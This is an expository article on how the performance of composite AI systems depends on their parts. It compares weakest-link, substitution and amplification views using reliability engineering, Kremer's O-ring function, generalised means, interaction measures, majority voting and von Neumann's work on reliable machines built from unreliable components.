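# Weakest links and complementary strengths in composite AI systems

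## Composite AI systems and the rules for combining their parts

A composite AI system does a task by combining several parts, at least one of them an AI model. The other parts can be more AI models or ordinary software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is a simple example. Researchers usually call such a system a "compound AI system". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), an article on the website AIhub, defined it as a system that tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components" and argued that the best results in AI increasingly came from such systems. Researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline", according to *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

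Anyone building a composite AI system, or forecasting what one will be able to do, needs some idea of how its performance depends on that of its parts. Attaching a much better model to a poor search tool gains little if the worst part sets the limit, but may gain a great deal if a strong part can cover for a weak one. The disagreement between these two views is partly about facts, but much of it comes from wording and arithmetic, which can be resolved before looking at any evidence.

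### An example with three parts

A composite AI system might, for example, answer questions about enzymes. Its orchestrator is a general language model that reads the user's request, selects which tools to call and with what inputs, and writes the answer. It can call a search tool, which retrieves papers and database records, and a specialist model, which uses an enzyme's sequence to predict the temperature at which the enzyme stops working.

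Suppose a user asks which of three newly published enzymes would best survive in hot water. The orchestrator has the search tool fetch the three sequences, passes them to the specialist model, and compares the predictions. Engineers call this a series arrangement because both tools must succeed. The search tool must fetch the right sequences, and the specialist model must make good predictions from them.

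Suppose the user pastes in the sequence of one well-studied enzyme and asks for its limit. Someone has probably measured it, so the search tool may find the figure. If it doesn't, the specialist model can predict it. Either tool is enough, so this is a parallel arrangement.

The parts are the same in both cases, and only the request has changed. The formal description in Lee and colleagues' survey allows for this by representing a system as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and each link switches on or off depending on the query and intermediate results. So a system can be only as good as its worst part for one kind of request but not for another.

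### Composition rules

A composition rule is a function that gives the performance of the whole system from the performance of its parts. We assume for now that the orchestrator makes no mistakes. If the search tool succeeds on a fraction p₁ = 0.9 of its subtasks and the specialist model on p₂ = 0.3, the common rules give very different values for the system's performance.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Where it fits |
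|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(p₁, p₂) | 0.3 | The task needs both parts, and the better one never fails where the worse one succeeds |
| Product (series) | p₁p₂ | 0.27 | The task needs both parts, and they fail independently |
| Parallel | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | 0.93 | Either part is enough, and they fail independently |
| Maximum | max(p₁, p₂) | 0.9 | Either part is enough, but the worse one adds no successes of its own |
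| Average | (p₁ + p₂)/2 | 0.6 | Each part handles half of the tasks |

The product of the parts' success rates is lower than the lowest single rate. Out of 100 tasks, the specialist model gets 30 right, and the search tool then causes one in ten of those to fail, which leaves 27. A series of independent parts always does worse than its worst part unless all the others are perfect, so the proverb about the weakest link, if anything, overstates how well such a system performs.

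On any single run, the minimum and product rules give the same result, because each part either works (1) or fails (0), and the minimum of ones and zeros equals their product. Over many runs the two rules can differ, depending on how the parts' failures overlap. The search tool fails on 10 tasks in 100, and the specialist model fails on 70. With the two in series, if the search tool's 10 failures all fall among the specialist's 70, the system succeeds on 30 tasks, as the minimum rule predicts. If they all fall among the 30 tasks the specialist would have completed, the system succeeds on only 20. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 27, as the product rule predicts. With the two in parallel, the system succeeds on 90 tasks if the specialist succeeds only where the search tool does, and on 100 if it covers all of the search tool's failures. The minimum is therefore the best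 case for parts in series, and the maximum is the worst case for parts in parallel.

Independence is a strong assumption. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, remark that reliability engineers may often adopt it for mathematical convenience, and give the example of power generators under a common environmental stress. AI parts can share weaknesses too. A common-cause failure, which affects several parts at once, lowers the reliability of a parallel arrangement towards the maximum of its parts' reliabilities.

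The parallel formula also relies on the unstated assumption that something can recognise the right answer when the two parts disagree. On questions that either tool could answer, an orchestrator that picks a tool by coin toss scores 0.6, and one that always picks the search tool scores 0.9. To reach 0.93, the orchestrator needs a checker, a part that accepts or rejects candidate answers, to identify which tool is right on each question.

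The terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" come from the economics of public goods. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a shared good is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may instead be the minimum, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain and so holds a veto, or the maximum, as when there is a single prize and anyone's effort might win it. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to that paper, also described intermediate rules that rank the contributions from smallest to largest and weight the smaller ones more. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse part and 0.2 on the better, the enzyme system would score 0.42.

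Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to computer systems, using a city's defences as an illustration. Safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest. Varian adds that many systems are a mixture. In this literature the minimum is taken over effort, and a separate function then converts effort into a chance of success. In engineering, a series system's chance of success is the product of its parts' chances. Writers use "weakest link" for both rules, although they give different numbers.

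### One formula for the rules in between

Minimum, average and maximum all belong to one family, the generalised mean. For two parts with scores x₁ and x₂ and an exponent r, it is

M = ((x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ) / 2)^(1/r).

The weak part counts more as the exponent r decreases. Bergstrom (2015) shows in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution* that the production functions economists use most are weighted versions of this mean, and that r determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

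| Exponent r | Name | Result for 0.9 and 0.3 | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (average) | 0.60 | Infinite |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0.52 | 1 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Minus infinity (as a limit) | Minimum | 0.30 | 0 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm shifts its ratio of two inputs towards the one that has become relatively cheaper, for each 1% change in their relative price. For example, a developer might divide a budget between better search and a better specialist model. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of search quality leads the developer to raise the ratio of search quality to specialist quality by about 5%. At zero, the ratio doesn't change, because extra search quality is useless without specialist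 quality to match. At infinity, the whole budget goes to whichever is cheaper per unit of result. As r rises towards plus infinity, the mean approaches the maximum, but above r = 1 the elasticity formula gives negative values, which can't be interpreted in this way.

Papers differ in the sign they give the exponent, which can mislead readers. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), meant to measure how much industries and firms could gain from AI, puts a minus sign in front of its exponent, so its elasticity is 1/(1 + ρ). Its setting of ρ = 5 corresponds to r = −5 here and to an elasticity of one sixth. For 0.9 and 0.3, this gives 0.34, close to the minimum. The index uses this rule to keep the idea of a bottleneck (the part whose improvement would raise performance most) without letting a measurement error in one score determine the result, as it could under a strict minimum.

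Two of the rules in the first table, series and parallel, are not generalised means. A generalised mean always falls between the lowest and highest scores, but the series result (0.27) is below both parts' scores and the parallel result (0.93) is above both. For two parts, the series rule is the square of the geometric mean. Squaring changes the system's score but not the trade-off between the parts, so the series rule also has an elasticity of 1. Two rules can therefore have the same elasticity and still give different system scores.

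The choice of exponent can matter more than the data. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which calls the exponent p, Fourati (2025) applied the generalised mean to published scores for two OpenAI models across ten cognitive domains. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58% on the arithmetic mean. On the geometric mean they scored 0 and 16%, and on the harmonic mean both scored 0. GPT-5 had a score of zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes any mean with an exponent of zero or less equal zero. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16% only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive floor to keep the formula from collapsing. A floor a million times smaller would have cut it to about 4%. These scores measure the abilities of single models, not the parts of a composite system, but the same difficulty applies to composite systems. The right exponent depends on what the task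 demands of the parts, and their scores contain no information about that.

### Two meanings of "complementary"

In everyday use, two parts are complementary when the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of the other. For example, the search tool finds published measurements, and the specialist model handles enzymes that nobody has measured. In economics, two inputs are complements when having more of one makes an additional unit of the other more valuable, as with nuts and bolts.

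Two tools can be complementary in one of these senses but not the other. On questions that either tool could answer, a specialist model that fills gaps in the search results reduces the value of improving the search tool, because fewer answers depend on it. An economist would call the two tools substitutes, even if their strengths fit together well. The question about three new enzymes requires both tools to do different jobs, so in that case they are complementary in both senses.

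The confusion matters because the best-known model of weak links is a model of economic complements. In the O-ring production function of the economist Michael Kremer, output is proportional to the product of the quality of every task. One bad task drags down the whole product, and for the same reason an improvement in one task is worth more when the others go well. Setting "weakest links" against "complementary strengths" as two rival theories therefore runs separate things together. There are at least three views:

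- On the weakest-link view, every part has to work, so a poor part holds the system down whatever the quality of the rest.
- On the substitution view, one part's strength makes up for another's weakness.
- On the amplification view, better parts make each other more valuable.

The weakest-link and amplification views can rest on the same product rule. The weakest-link view concerns the level of performance, which one weak part keeps low, while the amplification view concerns the return on the next improvement, which rises as the other parts get better. For example, when a search tool and a specialist model work in series, raising the search tool from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 3 percentage points to the system's performance if the specialist is at 0.3 and 5 points if it is at 0.5.

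### Measuring the interaction between two parts

Economic complements and substitutes can be told apart by experiment. Run the system in four versions: with both parts working, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Write S₁₁, S₁₀, S₀₁ and S₀₀ for the four success rates. The interaction is

S₁₁ − S₁₀ − S₀₁ + S₀₀.

This is the gain from the second part when the first works, minus the gain when the first does not. Eryilmaz and colleagues call it by its engineering name, joint reliability importance. A positive value means the parts are complements, and a negative value means they are substitutes. For two parts in series, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, since the second part is useful only if the first works. For two parts in parallel, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

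The test also works for partial upgrades, such as one that raises the search tool from 0.8 to 0.9 and one that raises the specialist model from 0.3 to 0.5.

| Arrangement | Neither upgrade | Better search | Better specialist | Both upgrades | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 24% | 27% | 40% | 45% | +2 points |
| Parallel | 86% | 93% | 90% | 95% | −2 points |

In both rows, the size of the interaction is the product of the two upgrades, 0.1 × 0.2. It would be zero under the average rule. It would also be zero here under the minimum rule, because the search tool is not the limiting part before or after the specialist model is upgraded. Under the minimum rule, it would be positive only if that upgrade made the specialist model better than the old search tool, so that improving search would also improve the system.

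The sign of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured on a difference scale or a ratio scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.0095 with smoking alone, 0.0067 with asbestos alone and 0.0450 with both. On the difference scale, the interaction is +0.0299, so the two together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. On the ratio scale, the interaction is the combined relative risk divided by the product of the two separate ones, and a value of 1 means no interaction. Here the value is 0.78, a negative interaction. If both factors have an effect, the absence of interaction on one of these scales implies its presence on the other.

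The same can happen with upgrades to an AI system. Suppose the success rate is 20% with neither upgrade, 40% with better search, 50% with a better specialist model and 80% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is +10, so the upgrades look like complements. In ratios, they look like substitutes, because they multiply success by 2 and 2.5 separately but only by 4 together, and no interaction would mean multiplying it by 5. The series row in the table above has a positive interaction in percentage points but none in ratios, since 45/24 equals 27/24 times 40/24. The parallel row has no interaction in ratios of *failure* rates.

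A claim that two AI parts "amplify each other" is incomplete unless it specifies a scale, and the choice of scale depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol favour differences for deciding where to spend limited resources, because differences show how many more people benefit. In one of their examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses cure three extra people there and five in the second. For a developer choosing which part to improve, solved tasks correspond to cured patients, so percentage points are the natural choice. Ratios suit the question of whether the parts act as successive stages. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, uses the multiplicative scale for that reason, since in its model early risk factors act first and later ones modify the outcome.

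Supporting a claim of interaction also takes a lot of data. Walter and Belo (2023) observe in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that medical trials testing two treatments in all four combinations are often too small to detect interactions. In the enzyme system, if each version were tested on a separate sample of tasks, it would take about 8,700 tasks per version for the 2-point interaction in the series row to be twice its standard error. Benchmarks with a few hundred tasks can show that an upgrade helps, but they will usually miss an interaction of this size.

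### Unreliability and lack of reach

Two very different specialist models could score 0.3 on a benchmark that allows one attempt per enzyme. One has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the enzyme. The other is always right about the 30% of enzymes that resemble its training data and always wrong about the rest. The first model is unreliable, meaning that it sometimes fails at a subtask it can do, while the second lacks reach, meaning that there are subtasks at which it never succeeds.

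The two models behave differently when the system can retry. If each model gets three attempts and a checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one, the unreliable model succeeds on 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of enzymes. The other model fails on the same enzymes every time, so it stays at 30%. In series with the search tool, which succeeds 90% of the time, the two systems reach about 59% and 27%. Further attempts raise the first figure towards the search tool's limit of 90% but don't change the second. The second system needs a part that can handle the enzymes its model can't, for instance another specialist trained on other enzyme families.

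Running a part on the same subtasks several times shows whether it is unreliable or lacks reach. An unreliable part succeeds on different subtasks from run to run, while a part that lacks reach succeeds on the same ones every time. Real parts will usually show some of both, and the boundary depends partly on how many attempts the system can make. If a model gets a subtask right once in 10,000 attempts, that subtask is out of reach for a system limited to ten tries, but a system with 100,000 tries and a dependable checker will almost certainly solve it.

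## The weakest-link view: every part has to work

The weakest-link view starts from work in which partial success is worth little. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the aleximas newsletter, gives the examples of a cook who finishes most of a recipe, a drummer who mostly keeps time and a programmer whose code works in places. We wouldn't say that these people do most of their job.

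The newsletter criticizes a common way of forecasting AI's effect on employment. Forecasters split a job into tasks, calculate the share that AI can do or speed up, and treat that share as a measure of how much the job will change. This is reasonable if the tasks are separable, meaning that the quality of one doesn't affect the value of the others, but in most real jobs they probably aren't. If an AI system can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks, someone still has to do the twentieth well, or the other 19 may be worthless.

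The same reasoning applies to tools used in series, such as the search tool and the specialist model in the enzyme example. When one fails, the other's correct output is wasted.

### Kremer's O-ring production function

The newsletter's model of a job comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer also notes that garments with slight flaws sell at half price, and that a company with a good product and careful accounts can still fail through bad marketing.

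Kremer's function for the expected output of a firm is

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B.

- E(y) is expected output, the average over good and bad luck.
- n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each for simplicity.
- qᵢ is the quality of the work on task i, defined as the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that task.
- k is the amount of capital, such as machinery, and α sets how quickly output rises with it.
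- B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly.

For a composite AI system, the product in brackets matters most, since the other terms only set the scale. A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the output, one who always preserves 95% of the output's value, or one who reduces the value by a tenth half of the time. If every mistake ruins the output, the product in brackets is the series rule from the enzyme example. Kremer's definition also covers work that is flawed but still useful, such as a literature search that misses one relevant paper.

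The weakest-link view depends mainly on the assumptions that mistakes in different tasks are independent and that quantity can't replace quality within a single production process. A firm can double its output by copying the whole process, but it can't replace one good chef, copywriter or quarterback with two mediocre ones.

Under these assumptions small differences in quality become large differences in output. With ten tasks, a firm whose workers all have a quality of 0.95 keeps 60% of the product's value, and a firm at 0.90 keeps 35%. Kremer also considers an economy in which quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the return on better work in every other task. (The same multiplication produces Kremer's best-known result, that workers of similar skill end up in the same firms.)

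Under the product rule, the answer doesn't depend on how finely one divides the work. A waiter's work can count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the payment) with a quality of about 0.99 each. Either way, it contributes 0.97 to the product. Risk grows only when more things can go wrong, as in making a car rather than a bicycle.

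Kremer also looks at production in stages, where workers can notice a spoiled item and stop work on it. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt added the face and hands. A late mistake destroys more finished work than an early one, so the most skilled people belong at the end. In an AI system with independent steps, putting the most reliable models last wouldn't change the chance of success if their reliabilities stayed the same, but it would reduce the computation wasted on failed attempts.

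Kremer's evidence is a list of facts about economies that the function would explain, such as that rich countries specialise in complicated products and that secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. Kremer grants that each fact may have other causes. These facts are not evidence about AI systems, and the function applies to such systems only as far as its assumptions fit them. The assumption about quantity looks the most doubtful, because an AI system can easily run a second model on the same task. Kremer gives the human equivalent, a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails, and notes that the interaction between the two workers' skills is then negative.

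### Which part to improve first

Reliability engineers reached the same multiplication from the study of machines. They write h for the chance that a whole system works, and for independent parts in series h = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. They also have a standard way to say how much each part matters, which Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of slides for a textbook on system reliability, traces to the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum. Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the system's reliability rises as one part's reliability rises and the others stay the same:

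I(i) = ∂h/∂pᵢ = h(when part i works) − h(when part i fails).

The two expressions are equal because h is linear in each pᵢ. This value is also the probability that part i is critical, meaning that, given the state of the other parts, the system works if part i works and fails if it doesn't. In a series system a part is critical when all the others work, so its importance is the product of their reliabilities. That product is largest for the least reliable part, because it leaves out the lowest reliability. In a parallel system the ranking reverses and the most reliable part has the highest importance, so the advice to fix the worst part first applies only to series systems.

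A system might have eleven steps in series, ten that each succeed 95% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time.

| Change | System's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Make one strong step perfect | 31.5% |
| Make all ten strong steps perfect | 50.0% |
| Raise the weak step to 95% | 56.9% |

Bringing the weak step up to the standard of the others helps more than perfecting all ten of the others. On Birnbaum's measure, the weak step has an importance of 0.60 and each strong step 0.32, so a one-point improvement in the weak step helps only about twice as much as one in a strong step. The weak step also has 50 points of room for improvement, compared with 5 for a strong step, and this accounts for most of the difference in benefit. Rausand's slides give a second measure, improvement potential, which is importance multiplied by room for improvement. It is 0.299 for the weak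 step and 0.016 for a strong one, a ratio of 19 to 1.

Because nobody can buy a perfect part, the "credible" improvement potential uses the best available part instead. This can change the ranking. If the best available specialist model would raise the weak step only from 50% to 52%, the system would gain 1.2 points, less than it would gain from perfecting a single strong step. A developer with a fixed budget should also compare gains per dollar.

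Once the weak step reaches 95%, all eleven steps are equally good, so there is no weakest link left to fix, but the system still fails 43% of the time. To succeed on 90% of tasks, it would need every step to succeed about 99% of the time. The long chains of steps that AI agents carry out would need even more reliable steps.

Birnbaum's definition assumes that parts fail independently. When parts can fail from a common cause, the system's reliability no longer depends only on their separate reliabilities, and the derivative has no clear meaning. Engineers sometimes use the definition's other form, which compares the system's reliability given that the part works with its reliability given that the part fails. This can mislead too, because one part's failure is then a sign that others have probably failed. Developers of AI systems can avoid this problem by replacing the part's output with a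 correct one, then with a useless one, and measuring the difference in success on the same tasks.

### An experiment with a team of AI agents

In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a simulated software team. Five AI agents acted as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, and the researchers scored each project by how many of six required functions it completed. With the language model Qwen Plus in every role, the team completed all six. The researchers then put a much weaker model, Qwen1.5 32B, into one role at a time.

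Every substitution lowered the completion rate, but by very different amounts. A weak engineer made the project fail, while a weak product manager or project manager only lowered the score. A weak tester lowered the completion rate but also reduced costs, because it found fewer defects and sent less work back to the engineer. Quality in Kremer's formula therefore depends on both the model and its role, and a general ranking of models is a poor guide to it.

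Xu and colleagues next added weak members one after another. Under the minimum rule, a team with several weak members would do as well as a team with only the most damaging of them. Its completion rate was lower, and close to the product of the separate effects. This favours Kremer's rule over the minimum rule, but the evidence is thin. A weak engineer alone brings the completion rate to roughly zero, so both rules predict roughly zero for any team that includes one. The rules predict different results only for teams with two or three weak members and a strong engineer, and these were tested on a single type of project with models that are now old.

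The experiment also illustrates how a weak part wastes the work of the others. Teams just below the ability the project required wrote a lot of code, at a normal cost per line, and completed nothing. Xu and colleagues call this the "Sisyphus predicament". A manager who tracked only the volume of code would not have noticed the problem until the end.

A similar pattern may hold within a single model. Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested language models on tasks that combine several abilities and found that the weakest ability limits performance, a result they named the "Law of the Weakest Link". *GUIDE* (2025), a paper about advising researchers on their ideas, summarises the study and includes the criticism that its experiments did not extend to real-world settings.

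### The dispute over averaging abilities

If weak abilities limit a model, an average of its abilities will overstate what it can do. Researchers have argued over this in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence, and weights each at 10%. Fourati's starting scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5 come from this paper, although another version of it gives GPT-5 57%. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing how the arithmetic works.

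Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the weakest-link view. They compare a mind to an engine, "ultimately constrained by its weakest components", and point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They address this by publishing the ten separate scores next to the total. They defend equal weights because they reward breadth, but call them one of many possible choices.

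Fourati's remedy is to change the total. Since no single exponent of the generalised mean is obviously right, Fourati averages the results over all exponents from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean):

integrated score = ½ ∫ M(r) dr, for r from −1 to 1.

On this stricter measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Both scores are far lower than on the plain average, so AI looks further from the goal. But the relative improvement is larger, because the score more than triples while the plain average roughly doubles.

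Much of this depends on the floor Fourati substitutes for a score of zero, which is 0.0001%. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's integrated score would be about 36% and GPT-4's about 12%. Each ability is scored in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to separate a true score of 0.0001% from one of 1%. Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's integrated score of 24%, calculated with the lower floor, is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The higher floor would widen the gap, and there is no strong reason to expect percentages on two such different scales to agree.

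The floor also affects how much an improvement raises the score. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would rise from 58% to 61%, while its integrated score would rise from 24% to about 55%. Of those 31 points, 12 would come from raising memory storage from zero to 1%, though a memory that works 1% of the time is hardly worth that much.

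The integrated score and the plain average roughly agree when no score is near zero. Fourati also applied the measure to 17 published benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 23% on each, and its integrated score was 67%, compared with a plain average of 72%.

Taken literally, the proverb means scoring a system by its strict minimum. Fourati rejects this because the total would then change only when the worst score improved. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 did better on seven of the ten abilities. In the eleven-step example, perfecting all ten strong steps raises the system's success rate from 30% to 50% but leaves the minimum at 50%. The minimum also depends on how the system is divided into parts. Splitting the weak step into two independent halves that each succeed 71% of the time raises the minimum from 50% to 71%, even though the system is the same.

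### A list of abilities is not a chain

A more basic objection than those above is that a weakest-link formula may not suit a list of abilities at all. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) observes that the maxim that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link presupposes a chain. Reynolds is writing about evidence, but the point also applies to abilities. The eleven steps form a chain because every task passes through all of them. But a model can check a spreadsheet without hearing anything, so abilities such as hearing, arithmetic and memory storage are links only in tasks that require them.

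One ability can sometimes substitute for another that a task seems to require. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", such as giving a model a very long text to read because it cannot store memories, or attaching a search tool because its recall is unreliable. They argue that these workarounds hide real weaknesses, and that long texts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the model alone. But using a search tool to make up for poor recall is normal in a composite system, so it would be a mistake to count the model's recall as a fatal weakness there.

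Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposed a different repair, which keeps the average but gives more weight to abilities that others depend on. Reynolds argues that a system that stores nothing cannot build on experience, whereas a slow one can still learn and reason. Yet Reynolds' illustrative weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7% of the total, and applying them to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to 64%. Changing the weights in an average can't turn a missing ability into a bottleneck unless that ability has most of the weight. Reynolds' longer-term plan is more promising. It would degrade one ability at a time and measure how far performance falls in the others, which would be close to measuring Birnbaum's importance directly.

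A detail in the same paper shows a problem with Fourati's measure, which is that its result depends on how psychologists divided up the abilities. According to Reynolds, the theory behind the ten abilities treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list them separately, and GPT-5 scored 0 on storage and 40% on retrieval. If the two are merged into one ability with a score of 20%, the list no longer contains a zero, and GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. Kremer's waiter contributed the same amount whether the job was counted as one task or three, because the qualities of the three tasks multiplied to equal the quality of the one. Scores on a list of abilities have no such relation to each other, so merging or splitting abilities can change the result.

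Later work has dealt with some of these problems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) scores how well an AI system suits an activity with a weighted geometric mean, taking the weights from a questionnaire about what the activity requires. A model's poor hearing would therefore lower its score much more for transcription than for contract drafting. The method measures capabilities on a scale that never reaches zero, so it needs no floor. The paper uses the geometric mean because it fits this scale, but that doesn't show whether performance at work combines in the same way.

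*Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) proposes a measure of a country's capacity for mental work, including work done with AI. The measure credits AI-related capacity only to the extent that both opportunity and governance are present. The paper is unusually clear that this rule answers a policy question about what deserves credit, and that agreement with earlier research does not prove that economies combine the two in this way. As a caution, it cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which countries with higher scores on a preparedness index had more deaths per person early on, and the relationship reversed only later. Such a rule is hard to check against outcomes for countries, but easier to check for an AI system, because a developer can replace one part and run the same tasks again.

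## The substitution view: one part's strength makes up for another's weakness

On the substitution view, a weak part limits a system only if the designer leaves the system dependent on it. The designer can add spare parts, delegate a subtask to a part that does it better, or let the orchestrator route around a part that has failed. Adding spares is the oldest of these methods, and engineers worked out its arithmetic long before language models existed.

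### Spare parts and majority votes

*Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a space probe whose computer lasts 30 months on average. If the computer fails at a constant rate, it has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. A second computer that stays off until the first one fails raises the chance to 81%. Engineers call this standby redundancy. Under active redundancy, where both computers run from the start, the chance would be about 70%, because the spare might fail before the first one did.

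The 81% depends on a switch that always detects the failure and turns on the spare. If the switch worked less than about 69% of the time, running both computers would be safer. A language model doesn't wear out while it waits, so the main advantage of keeping an AI spare on standby is that the operator pays for it only when the system calls it. Standby still needs a reliable switch, though, and an orchestrator can easily detect that a search tool has crashed but not that a specialist model has made a wrong prediction.

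Some systems need a minimum number of their parts to work. A k-out-of-n system works if at least k of its n parts do. If the parts are independent and each has reliability p, the system's reliability is

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. For two out of three this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. With parts at 0.9, it comes to 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972.

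| Parts that must work | Each part at 0.9 | Each part at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 (series) | 0.729 | 0.027 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 0.972 | 0.216 |
| 1 of 3 (parallel) | 0.999 | 0.657 |

The middle row describes a majority vote. It suits AI models because agreement between them can replace a checker. But voting makes the result worse when the parts are usually wrong: if each is right 30% of the time, the vote is right only 22% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design for voting among calls to a language model, therefore assumes that error rates are below one half and that errors are independent. Errors may well not be independent when models have similar training.

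Voting is also less useful when the parts differ in quality. Two models with 90% accuracy and one with 30% reach 86% by majority vote, so the vote prevents most of the damage from the weak model, but either good model would do better alone. *More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals from images of web pages. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs, which is far better than the weakest model and no better than the best, although nine substances are too few to distinguish the vote from the best model with confidence.

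The one failure happened when a server error removed Gemini's answer. This turned a two-out-of-three system into a series system, in which both remaining models had to agree, and it failed because one of them had left out a statement.

Voting also adds a part, the program that counts the votes. If this program fails with probability v, and the models vote for a wrong answer with probability Φ, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ. Adding more models cannot bring this below v. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a vote counter failing 5% of the time would erase most of voting's advantage over the middle model.

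### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann had encountered the same limit decades earlier. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956, he asked whether a machine could be more reliable than its components. At first it seems that it can't, because a single final component produces the output, and the machine is no more reliable than that component.

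The components in this theory are simple switches, each of which gives the wrong output with probability ε. One kind, the majority organ, takes three signals and passes on whichever value appears at least twice. Suppose that three copies of a machine each give a wrong answer with probability η, independently, and a majority organ combines them. The combined answer is wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

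The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong, and the other terms account for mistakes by the majority organ. The designer can then make three copies of the new machine, combine them in the same way, and continue. With ε = 1%, an error rate of 30% falls to 22%, 13%, 6%, 2% and then about 1%, where it stays. With ε = 20%, an error rate of 20% rises to 26%, then 30%, and eventually to 50%, where the output carries no information. Repeated voting holds errors down when ε is below 1/6, but above that it adds errors faster than it removes them.

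A complete machine needs better components than this, because it has to compute as well as vote, and errors accumulate in the computing steps. For a full construction by this method, von Neumann's limit on the component error rate was 0.73%. The method was impractical because each additional step roughly tripled the number of components. A computation 160 steps deep would have needed more components than there are electrons in the universe.

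A second method, multiplexing, needed far fewer components. It carries every signal on a bundle of lines and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Layers that compute alternate with layers that restore the signal by pushing each bundle back towards all on or all off. Because no single component delivers the answer, the last component no longer limits reliability, and enough lines can make the error rate as low as the designer likes, provided that ε is below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

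These thresholds depend on the components and the method. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) proved an exact limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for formulas built from gates with two inputs. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates with more inputs.

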